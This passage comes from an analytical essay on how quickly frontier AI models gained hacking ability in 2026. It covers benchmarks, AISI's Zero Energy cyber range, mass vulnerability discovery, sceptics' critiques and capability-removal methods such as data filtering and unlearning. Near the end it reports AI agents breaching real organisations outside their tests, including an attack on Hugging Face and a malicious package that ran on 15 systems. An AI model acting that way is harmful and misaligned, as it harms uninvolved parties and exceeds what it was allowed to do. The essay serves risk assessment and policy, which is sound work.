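The estimate of seven months has its own weaknesses. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and the smart contract benchmark. Anthropic created the smart contract benchmark and ran its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although ExploitBench's creators checked Anthropic's results on their benchmark. The trend line is also based on little more than a year of models. The intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap, so the index doesn't show which was further ahead of the trend. It does show that two companies had models above the trend in the same month or so, which would be an odd coincidence if Mythos Preview's position were due to something only Anthropic had done.

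### Was Mythos Preview simply a bigger model?

A trend line plots progress against time, but models improve because developers change them. An unusually large model would land above the line even if the relationship between size and skill had not changed. This would fit the by-product explanation well, since developers don't make models larger in order to improve their exploits.

Anthropic hasn't published the size of Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but did worse on hacking tests. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, it completed 16.6 per cent of runs, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview is the larger model, that would explain why the newer Opus model hadn't caught up.

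But size can't account for Mythos Preview's whole lead. Some outside testers had an early, unfinished version, and Epoch AI found its hacking ability very close to that of GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Developers don't normally change a model's size between such checkpoints, so the difference most likely came from further training. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend and the April version about seven, so the later training may have supplied around half the lead.

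The large gain late in training fits the by-product explanation if the later training was more practice at programming and long tasks, as Anthropic's account implies. But that training could also have included work on attacks, as Beren suspects. In either case, the late gain somewhat weakens the idea that the skill came simply from scaling up.

### Zero Energy

In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI left open whether the spring 2026 models marked a new, faster trend. The next large step came with GPT-6 Astra in September. By then, AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

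Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate domains for the main business, management and research, with defences that include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. The model starts without login credentials for any of them. AISI planted no route to the goal, which is to recover the stored form of the main administrator's password in the research domain. This would give the model control of the Windows machines there.

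GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. With only 11 completed runs, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 76 per cent, but even that would be a very large increase over Sol. Greater willingness to attack is unlikely to explain the change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests when testers tried to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

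A setup error makes the failed forecast harder to interpret. A fault in the range's router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this position as "assumed compromise". AISI had made its prediction about the range it meant to build, but the one it ran had a shorter route. The error matters less for comparing the models, at least if Sol's runs had the same fault. AISI plans to test later versions from both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the skipped stage would have mattered.

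The jump looks much smaller on other tests of the same two OpenAI models. Astra's scores on ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber were only about 1.4 to 2.5 times Sol's. Zero Energy was the only test where the success rate rose from zero to 100%. It is a single network, so every run meets the same obstacles, and a model that can pass the hardest one will probably pass it again in the next run. Scores on a benchmark with hundreds of targets rise more gradually because they average over easy and hard targets.

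Pass rates also stop showing progress once a model reaches a perfect score. Both Astra models have perfect records, but Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. On a chart of success rates, progress would seem to jump and then stop.

AISI did see one change that may be more than an effect of scoring. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, and AISI says it had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. But the earlier ranges had planted routes. A model that can follow a planted route has little need for original research, so some of this behaviour might have appeared sooner on a range that required it.

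### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same flaw

Hacktron's researchers saw a similar jump in ability when they switched models mid-job. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company, while looking for flaws at AI developers, found that OpenAI's community forum depended on a vulnerable library for reading images. The researchers still had to turn the flaw into an exploit that ran their own code. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* quotes them as saying that Opus 4.8 "struggled across several sessions to produce a working exploit". Anthropic released Opus 5 the same day. An agent using the new model, running in a loop on a local copy of the forum software, produced an exploit within a few hours. Hacktron used it on the real forum on 25 July 2026 and reported the problem, which the developers have since fixed.

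This comparison is better controlled than most because the people, the flaw and the target stayed the same. But it is a single case, and several failed sessions don't prove that Opus 4.8 couldn't succeed. If it had a 30 per cent chance of success in each session, it would fail four times in a row about a quarter of the time. The researchers had also learned more about the target by the time they switched models, and the loop may have given Opus 5 more attempts than Opus 4.8 had.

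Opus 4.8 is moderately behind Anthropic's strongest model at causing crashes and much further behind at developing whole exploits, as one would expect from compounding. Epoch AI cites an internal Anthropic test on open-source software in which Opus 4.8 caused at least a crash 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for Mythos Preview and 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development.

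### How far general scores can forecast such steps

General scores predict the direction of hacking skill well, but its timing only roughly. Someone who extended the Cyber-ECI line in early 2026 would have expected a model like Mythos Preview within the year, but about seven months later than it arrived. That forecast is useful to a government deciding whether to prepare, but not precise enough for a developer deciding whether its next model needs restrictions at launch.

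The result of a particular test is much harder to predict. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to succeed at 97 per cent of steps and is right to within one percentage point. The model's chance of completing a 32-step attack could still be anywhere from 27 to 52 per cent. A forecast that is off by a few months could also predict the wrong result, because only a few months separated Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, from Astra, which always did. AISI tests leading models more closely than almost anyone outside the companies, but CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* relays AISI's statement that progress in 2026 was faster than it had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year.

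Exploit writing seemed to appear suddenly partly because a steep curve looks flat near the bottom. Sol scored zero on Zero Energy, which didn't show whether it had nearly succeeded or was nowhere close. With no planted route, there is also no fixed list of steps to count. ExploitBench avoids this problem because it scores 16 capabilities on the way to a full exploit. Before any model ran arbitrary code reliably, it would have shown that models since Opus 4.6 had begun to build the necessary parts.

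Running many attempts can serve the same purpose, and so can recording how much human help a model needs. Pedhapati suggested in the subtitle of his April account of those 20 hours that the next model might not need his help, and by July one needed little. Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts were a similar warning. They showed that the model could already complete every step, so the next one only had to do so more reliably.

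## How much of the gain shows up in real software and real networks?

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and concluded that it was clearly much better than earlier models at developing exploits. It was also very good at discovering vulnerabilities, but Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better it was than its predecessors, because companies had begun to spend far more on the search. A fair comparison would count the flaws each model finds for the same money, but hardly anyone publishes both the number of flaws found and the amount spent.

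Exploit writing also had more room to improve than flaw discovery. Opus 4.6 rarely succeeded at writing exploits but was already finding hundreds of real flaws, so any gain in discovery has to be measured against that baseline.

### The flood of reported flaws

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that after a month, most of the initial partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, and more than ten thousand between them. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

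Public records also show a rise. Epoch AI counted the high and critical flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations and found that the count was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. Flaws often enter the public record weeks after someone finds them, so these figures probably understate the rise. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* reports that, by October, Google's threat researchers had found that monthly disclosures of flaws across all software had more than doubled since January.

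The partners' accounts mostly agree. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Amazon's cloud division said the model did better than earlier ones, even on some of the company's best-tested systems. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was also using OpenAI's models, so not all of that work can be attributed to Mythos Preview. These companies had early access to a scarce product and may have wanted to stay on good terms with its maker.

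### How many of the flaws are real and severe?

A long list of reports means little if most are wrong or trivial. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that human experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* reports that Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 rated high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real, according to Anthropic's statement as quoted by longform.social, but confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical. So the reviewers lowered the severity rating of nearly a third of the real flaws.

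The two results don't necessarily conflict. A check limited to flaws rated high or critical can find ratings that were too high, but not ratings that were too low. The larger check also matters more in practice, because maintainers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first. If the same proportion held for all 6,202 flaws, about 3,900 would really be high or critical, which is still a large number for one search.

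Outsiders can verify only a small part of this. *Anthropic Glasswing receipts*, an analysis by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, found that after five months only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached a project's maintainers. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he accepted that the model was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but thought there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic has published cryptographic hashes of its undisclosed findings. These would reveal whether it had later changed a report, but they don't prove that the report is correct.

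### What more money can explain

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, added to the total. If the partners had spent a tenth of Anthropic's credits in the first month, ten thousand serious flaws would have cost $1,000 each. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD had already produced findings for less than that. The partners could therefore have found that many flaws by searching a lot of software with a good model for the first time, even if the model was not far more efficient than the one before it.

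The best evidence that the model itself made a difference comes from Firefox, which Mozilla was already searching for flaws with AI before Mythos Preview arrived. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, estimates that Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. In February and March 2026, with a purpose-built scaffold, Opus 4.6 and help from Anthropic's researchers, it fixed about 65 a month. In April it fixed 423, of which 271 came from the same kind of search with Mythos Preview. By this estimate, Opus 4.6 added about 40 fixes a month and Mythos Preview added nearly seven times as many.

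That comparison uses the same program and a roughly similar scaffold, but it doesn't control for budget. Mozilla may have run many more searches in April, and engineers may have shipped fixes that month for flaws they already knew about. Even so, spending alone would have had to rise about sevenfold in a month to explain the change, and probably more, because the easiest flaws are found first.

Price can also change which model looks better. XBOW tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on finding flaws in websites, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a writer who used to work in penetration testing. Mythos Preview did much better when both models had only the source code to work from. But GPT-5.5 costs much less to run, so a company with a fixed budget could run it many more times, and XBOW considered it probably the better choice for most purposes.

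### One flaw in curl

The best-known counterexample is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with tens of billions of installations. Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned its 178,000 lines of code, as its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes in *curl up 2026 summary* and an earlier post. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, with very few false alarms.

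Three other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than those tools did. He acknowledged that it might be a little better, and that curl was only one project.

Epoch AI took the result to mean that earlier tools had found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Others defended the model on similar grounds, saying that curl is exceptionally well tested and offers fewer points of attack than a browser. Both explanations assume that little was left to find, but within weeks of the scan, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project. By the end of June it had disclosed 18, including six found by the security company AISLE, according to Axios'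 *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). By November curl had confirmed 81 for the year, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May.

Most of those flaws were probably in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it, so the scan missed a lot. But it was a single scan, and Stenberg doesn't say how many runs it involved or what it cost. Anthropic had run the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times. The result is good evidence that one pass of Mythos Preview doesn't find every flaw, but much weaker evidence about what the model could find in many passes.

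A second test followed in November, when Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the service uses. The team's verdicts, as reported by Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, were:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

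The change proposed in the one wrong report would have introduced the flaw the report described. The scanner's accuracy was 91 per cent counting all 41 reports that described real problems, or 11 per cent counting only the five that described vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the second figure. Many reports described combinations of options that users are unlikely to choose. The scanner was good at detecting unexpected behaviour in the code but bad at assessing whether it would matter in practice.

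### Recognising a flaw and finding it

AISLE, which also found several of curl's earlier vulnerabilities, made the most widely quoted case against Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its researcher Stanislav Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to eight smaller models, most of them open-weight. All eight, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, identified the overflow in FreeBSD's file server. Only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning for the OpenBSD flaw, which involves numbers that wrap around. Another recovered most of it, and one classified the code as robust.

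Searching a whole program is harder than recognising a flaw in a given passage. AISLE's test gave models the right function out of many thousands, along with context such as the fact that a certain length came from a network packet. The question about OpenBSD even included an instruction to consider sequence numbers wrapping around, which is the central insight behind that flaw. A model searching the whole system would have to think of this itself, in the right place, with no hint that the place mattered.

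False alarms make the difference larger still. After a reader pointed out the problem, AISLE gave six of the models the FreeBSD function both before and after the fix, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected one. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a vulnerability, and a model always recognises those ten. Its usefulness then depends on how often it wrongly accuses a sound function:

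| False alarms on sound functions | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | about 6,700 | 0.15% |
| 1% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 50% |

One corrected function can't establish a model's general rate of false alarms, but the table shows why spotting every flaw isn't enough. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's real advantage in discovery may be in separating real flaws from false alarms. Because it is good at writing exploits, it can often prove that a suspected flaw is real before a person has to look at it.

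The security company Semgrep tried something between the two tasks. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, it gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and some open models tools and the whole files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None correctly identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep told them which function to look at. AISLE's success with smaller models on the FreeBSD function suggests that the wording and context of the request matter a great deal.

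Fort argues that a good scaffold can narrow the search enough for cheap models to do much of the work, though he doesn't claim that small models can find these flaws unaided. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a scanner built around such a scaffold, which AISLE tested on both faulty and corrected code. With cheap models, the scanner rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE doesn't claim that it rediscovered the OpenBSD one. Another project, described in APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026), reproduced the OpenBSD crash, though a person had to steer its first run.

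AISLE sells a scanner of this kind, and Schneier, who has cited its research, reportedly advises the company. But some of its results don't depend on experiments it designed. It counts more than 180 flaws in over 30 projects that outsiders have confirmed, many of them from before Mythos Preview. These findings are strong evidence that earlier models could find real vulnerabilities with expert help. AISLE's results provide little evidence about exploit development, because it only asked its models to describe an attack on FreeBSD, and none proposed the staged delivery that Mythos Preview had used.

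### The Linux and Firefox results of November 2026

OpenAI later published the details and cost of a search for flaws in the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the company ran groups of agents on the latest kernel in mid-October. One group picked out the security-relevant code that an ordinary user can reach, about 7 per cent of the total. A second group read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724.

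The final group of agents tried to turn the most promising flaws into exploits against a common version of Linux with its standard defences on. They wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Some of these used the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices, or about $1,280 per vulnerability, not counting the time people spent reviewing the results.

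Human review was necessary. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but 20 of them had gained control through an unknown flaw instead of the intended one. The agents' explanation of those 20 was wrong, and a patch based on it would have left the real flaw unfixed. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the intended flaw.

These results are much stronger evidence of skill at exploit development than at discovery. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* reports that GPT-5.5 Cyber had produced 24 exploits of this type, and says the newer report reads like marketing. The increase to 948 is about fortyfold, but OpenAI seems not to have said what the earlier search cost or how much of Linux it covered. Some of the increase surely comes from a bigger and better organised search. It is harder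 to attribute the agents' methods to spending. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI found ten techniques that were new to its researchers and to the outside specialists it consulted.

OpenAI also ran the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's programme that pays for attacks on a hardened Linux kernel with less exposed code. In 112 hours, the agents wrote 21 exploits that gave full control, at a total cost of $32,936. That is about $1,570 per exploit, not much more than on ordinary Linux. Google's programme had accepted 26 such exploits from all its participants in 2026. But Google hasn't accepted OpenAI's 21, and some of the human participants may have used AI too.

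Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla's ratings don't depend on the model's own judgement. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, says the browser had already been hardened with several generations of frontier models. GPT-6 Cyber therefore had to find flaws that those models had missed. Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the flaws by the time of the announcement, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*.

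The 81 flaws are better evidence of progress in discovery than the Linux count, because a later search should have found little, whatever it cost, if the earlier ones had exhausted what AI could find. However, some of the flaws may be in code that Mozilla had added since, and OpenAI hasn't published the price of this search. OpenAI believes that within a few years frontier models will probably be able to find whatever vulnerabilities a project contains, and that weaker models may be able to write exploits for them once they are public. Curl's experience suggests that many of those vulnerabilities will be minor.

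### The charge of hype

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, said the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic implied. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quotes a friend in cybersecurity who said it was unclear under what conditions the model had found flaws in software and what role people had played. Marcus still thought a model could do serious harm without being generally intelligent, and he called for government oversight of model releases.

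The objection about conditions was reasonable in April. OpenAI's Linux report has since addressed most of it for one large search by describing how agents and people divided the work, the cost and the error rate. More of the objection still applies to Project Glasswing, where most of the findings remain private.

In May, Insurance Journal published a Reuters analysis, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Isaac Evans, the head of Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought policymakers were overreacting. An experienced researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. The researcher also said Mythos Preview found more flaws with less detailed instructions. If so, it would matter more to people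 who didn't know how to instruct older models than to experts who did.

Later events support the researcher's point about checking and fixing. Curl's maintainers received so many reports that they had to change how they handle them, and OpenAI says finding possible flaws in Linux was not the difficult part of its search. The view that little had changed is less convincing for exploit development. OpenAI's agents wrote hundreds of working exploits in one run against a current system, and nobody had publicly shown an earlier model doing this.

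Other sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and caused no catastrophe after its general release. Some of those tests used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and others were so easy for both models that they couldn't show a difference. The lack of a catastrophe is also hard to interpret. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global risks, points out that safeguards may have worked, that attackers may be slow to adopt new tools, and that victims often don't notice a break-in for a long time. He gave a 50 per cent chance that people had overstated Mythos Preview's abilities, and he withdrew his claim that it could break into almost any computer. He now says that finding a serious flaw in every major system doesn't mean a model can combine enough flaws to get in.

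One of Anthropic's own results supports that caution. Nearly all the Firefox exploits that Mythos Preview wrote in April relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the model's rate of complete success fell from 72 to 4.4 per cent. Mythos Preview had become very good at exploiting the easier flaws but still usually failed on the rest.

### What the tests leave out

Real organisations have people and software watching for intruders. A test without them can't penalise a model for scanning every machine or trying thousands of passwords, though either might get a real attacker caught within minutes. Irregular's evasion results showed that a model can get better at exploits without getting much better at avoiding detection. So a model's success rate on an undefended network probably overstates its chances against a well-defended one.

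Most of the published discoveries also come from open-source software such as Linux, Firefox, curl, FreeBSD and OpenBSD, whose code anyone can read. The code of many commercial products and company systems isn't public. XBOW found that Mythos Preview's advantage was greatest when it had the source code. Models can work from machine code alone, but each step then takes more guesswork. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, ran a controlled test that came closer to these conditions. It put an AI model on the network of a mock power plant with almost no information, and the model told the industrial equipment apart from ordinary computers and found two zero-days in engineering software.

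The 948 Linux exploits work only if the attacker can already run code on the machine. They can then turn limited access into complete control. OpenAI nevertheless warns that on a machine without the latest patches, an ordinary account should be treated as full control if the attacker has enough resources. Google's researchers found that the number of flaws attackers exploit had risen in 2026 roughly in step with disclosures. Reuters reported that in May Google caught a criminal group that had used AI to discover an unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale. Despite this case, the overall rise could have causes other than AI.

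In 2026, models under test also broke into real organisations that were not meant to be part of any test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. These cases show that models can get into some live networks without anyone preparing a target. They don't give a success rate, because the companies haven't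 said how many other real systems the models tried and failed to enter.

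## Can a developer keep the coding skill and remove the hacking skill?

If offensive skill is a by-product of general training, it should be difficult to build a model that writes good software but can't attack it. Debugging, patching and exploiting a flaw all begin with the same close reading of the code, so a developer could delete every exploit tutorial from the training data and still have a model that can work out where a program fails. Deletion should do more to weaken a model's skill at the later stages of an attack, because programmers rarely need to know how malware authors work, how to get past a particular defence or how to hide from security staff.

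A developer can leave security material out of the training text, leave attack practice out of post-training, or train a finished model to unlearn its hacking skill. The developer can also leave the skill in place and restrict its use.

### Filtering the training data

The best evidence that filtering works comes from other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of the pre-training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens did less damage to other skills than filtering whole documents. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. The largest filtered models did about as well on medical text as unfiltered models trained with roughly a seven-thousandth of the computing power. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied filtering to a model with 6.9 billion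 parameters and found that the suppression withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to undo it.

Neither study tested hacking, which is harder to separate from the rest of the data. A model doesn't need to know drug doses to write a program, but a developer filtering out hacking would have to decide whether to remove bug reports, the notes attached to patches, textbook chapters on integer overflow and compiler manuals. Removing them would probably make the model's code less secure, but a model trained on them would have most of the background it needed to find the OpenBSD flaw.

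Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, tried to exclude a narrower set of material. It says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it kept "exploit corpora, malware source, and operational tradecraft" out of the training data for its model Beam. Tradecraft here means the practical methods of running an attack. Ordinary code stayed in, and coding skills made up 45 per cent of the mixture in the main stage between pre-training and post-training. It is less clear how thorough the filtering was. The pre-training filters Reflection describes cover duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the company leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models, so some exploit material may have remained in the general web text.

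Beam could still hack. Reflection tested it on 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, 40 on single skills and ten on long attack scenarios. The model worked alone at a command line, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. The models in the comparison each solved between one and six of the 14 hard challenges, and Beam had the second-highest count. That puts its total between 21 and 25, while the two best models solved 31. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, Beam's average success rate was between 43 and 60 per cent, depending on the type of task, but it didn't complete any long scenario.

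Beam's coding scores were good for an open-weight model. It scored 81.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 80.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. It beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on every coding test for which Reflection gives both scores, but trailed Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model. It ranked similarly on the hacking challenges, ahead of all the Western open-weight models but behind the leaders. If filtering had removed much of its hacking skill, Beam should have ranked lower in hacking than in coding.

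Rankings are too coarse to show whether the filter worked, and comparing Beam with other companies' models can't isolate the filter's effect because the models also differ in size, data and how often they refuse. Beam also ran in Reflection's own scaffold, which the company had not adapted for security work. A clean test would train two copies of the model that differed only in whether their training data included the exploit collections. Reflection already does something similar when it chooses data. It trains small models on a mixture that draws half its data from the source under test, then checks how their abilities change.

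Beam's weak result on the easy challenges is the most interesting sign of a possible effect. Most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them, yet few did as well as Beam on the hard ones. A model that reasoned poorly about programs should have done well on the easy challenges and poorly on the hard ones. A model that reasoned well but had not learned some standard techniques might fail easy challenges that others solve from memory. But refusals or an unsuitable scaffold could also explain Beam's pattern, which rests on only about five challenges.

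### The attempt to weaken Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried to lower the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. It released the model on 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), the company acknowledged that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's announcement said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them while leaving other abilities alone. The Decoder described this in a heading as deliberate throttling, but Anthropic claimed only that it had tried to reduce those capabilities.

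The announcement doesn't explain the method, give cyber scores, or state whether the experiment reduced coding skill. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. If the experiment did reduce coding skill, other improvements more than made up for it.

Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the difference isn't evidence that the method worked. A better test would compare Opus 4.7 with a copy that had the same training except for the experiment. The test would also have to be hard enough to reveal a loss of skill. Opus 4.6 had already solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, an online transcription of part of the Mythos Preview system card. A model could lose much of its skill at difficult exploits and still get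 a perfect score on those challenges.

Opus 4.7 evidently kept much of its cyber ability. In the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic ranks Opus 4.7 above Sonnet 5 at cyber tasks, though far below Mythos 5. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that block high-risk security requests, so the company apparently didn't think reducing the model's cyber ability was enough.

### Leaving out attack practice

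For its next two Opus models, Anthropic describes a simpler approach. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company says it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes whatever hacking skill the model has to general improvements. Anthropic ran the following tests with the models' safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
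|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets with complete control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Full Firefox exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Long attack scenarios completed (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The figure of 38.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 is doubtful. Epoch AI cites a crash rate of 61.5 per cent for that model on what appears to be the same test. The two numbers add up to 100, so one of them may be the failure rate.

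The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is some of the best evidence for the by-product explanation. According to Anthropic, neither model practised attacks, yet the number of full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Within hours of Opus 5's release, Hacktron's researchers used it to write their exploit for OpenAI's forum. Leaving attack practice out of training therefore doesn't keep exploit skill low for long. This evidence depends on Anthropic's description of its own training, and both models were presumably trained on public security writing.

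The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Opus 5 was almost as good at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into exploits. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate. That explanation would make sense if Mythos 5 had practised attacks and otherwise resembled Opus 5. If Mythos 5 had no such practice either, the gap must come from something else, such as Mythos 5 being a larger model.

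The gap also depends on the test. AISI found that an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges and completed one of them, The Last Ones, in eight of ten attempts. That range contains planted weaknesses such as reused passwords, so a model can get through it without writing the kind of exploit that Firefox requires. By September the gap between the two model lines was wide again on most tests, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations.

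### Unlearning

A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it, which researchers call unlearning. The developer collects a forget set, such as articles on exploit techniques, and a retain set of text that the model should continue to handle well. It then trains the model further to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −E(forget) + λ·E(retain)

Here E is the model's average error at predicting the text in each set. Because of the minus sign, training lowers L by making the model's predictions worse on the forget set. The other term penalises worse predictions on the retain set, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Developers have to limit the first term, because otherwise training can keep lowering L by making the forget-set predictions even worse, until the damage spreads to the model's other abilities.

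Another method changes the model's internal activity. Training pushes that activity towards a meaningless pattern when the model reads text from the forget set, but keeps it close to its original state when the model reads text from the retain set. Researchers introduced this method in 2024 alongside the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge related to dangerous work but leave out the most sensitive details. Each has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25 per cent.

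A low score on such a test would show that the model can no longer pick out the right facts, but not whether it can still find a flaw in a program it has never seen. Reflection, which used the chemistry questions to test Beam, similarly warns that they don't measure whether a model can apply its knowledge in a task with several steps.

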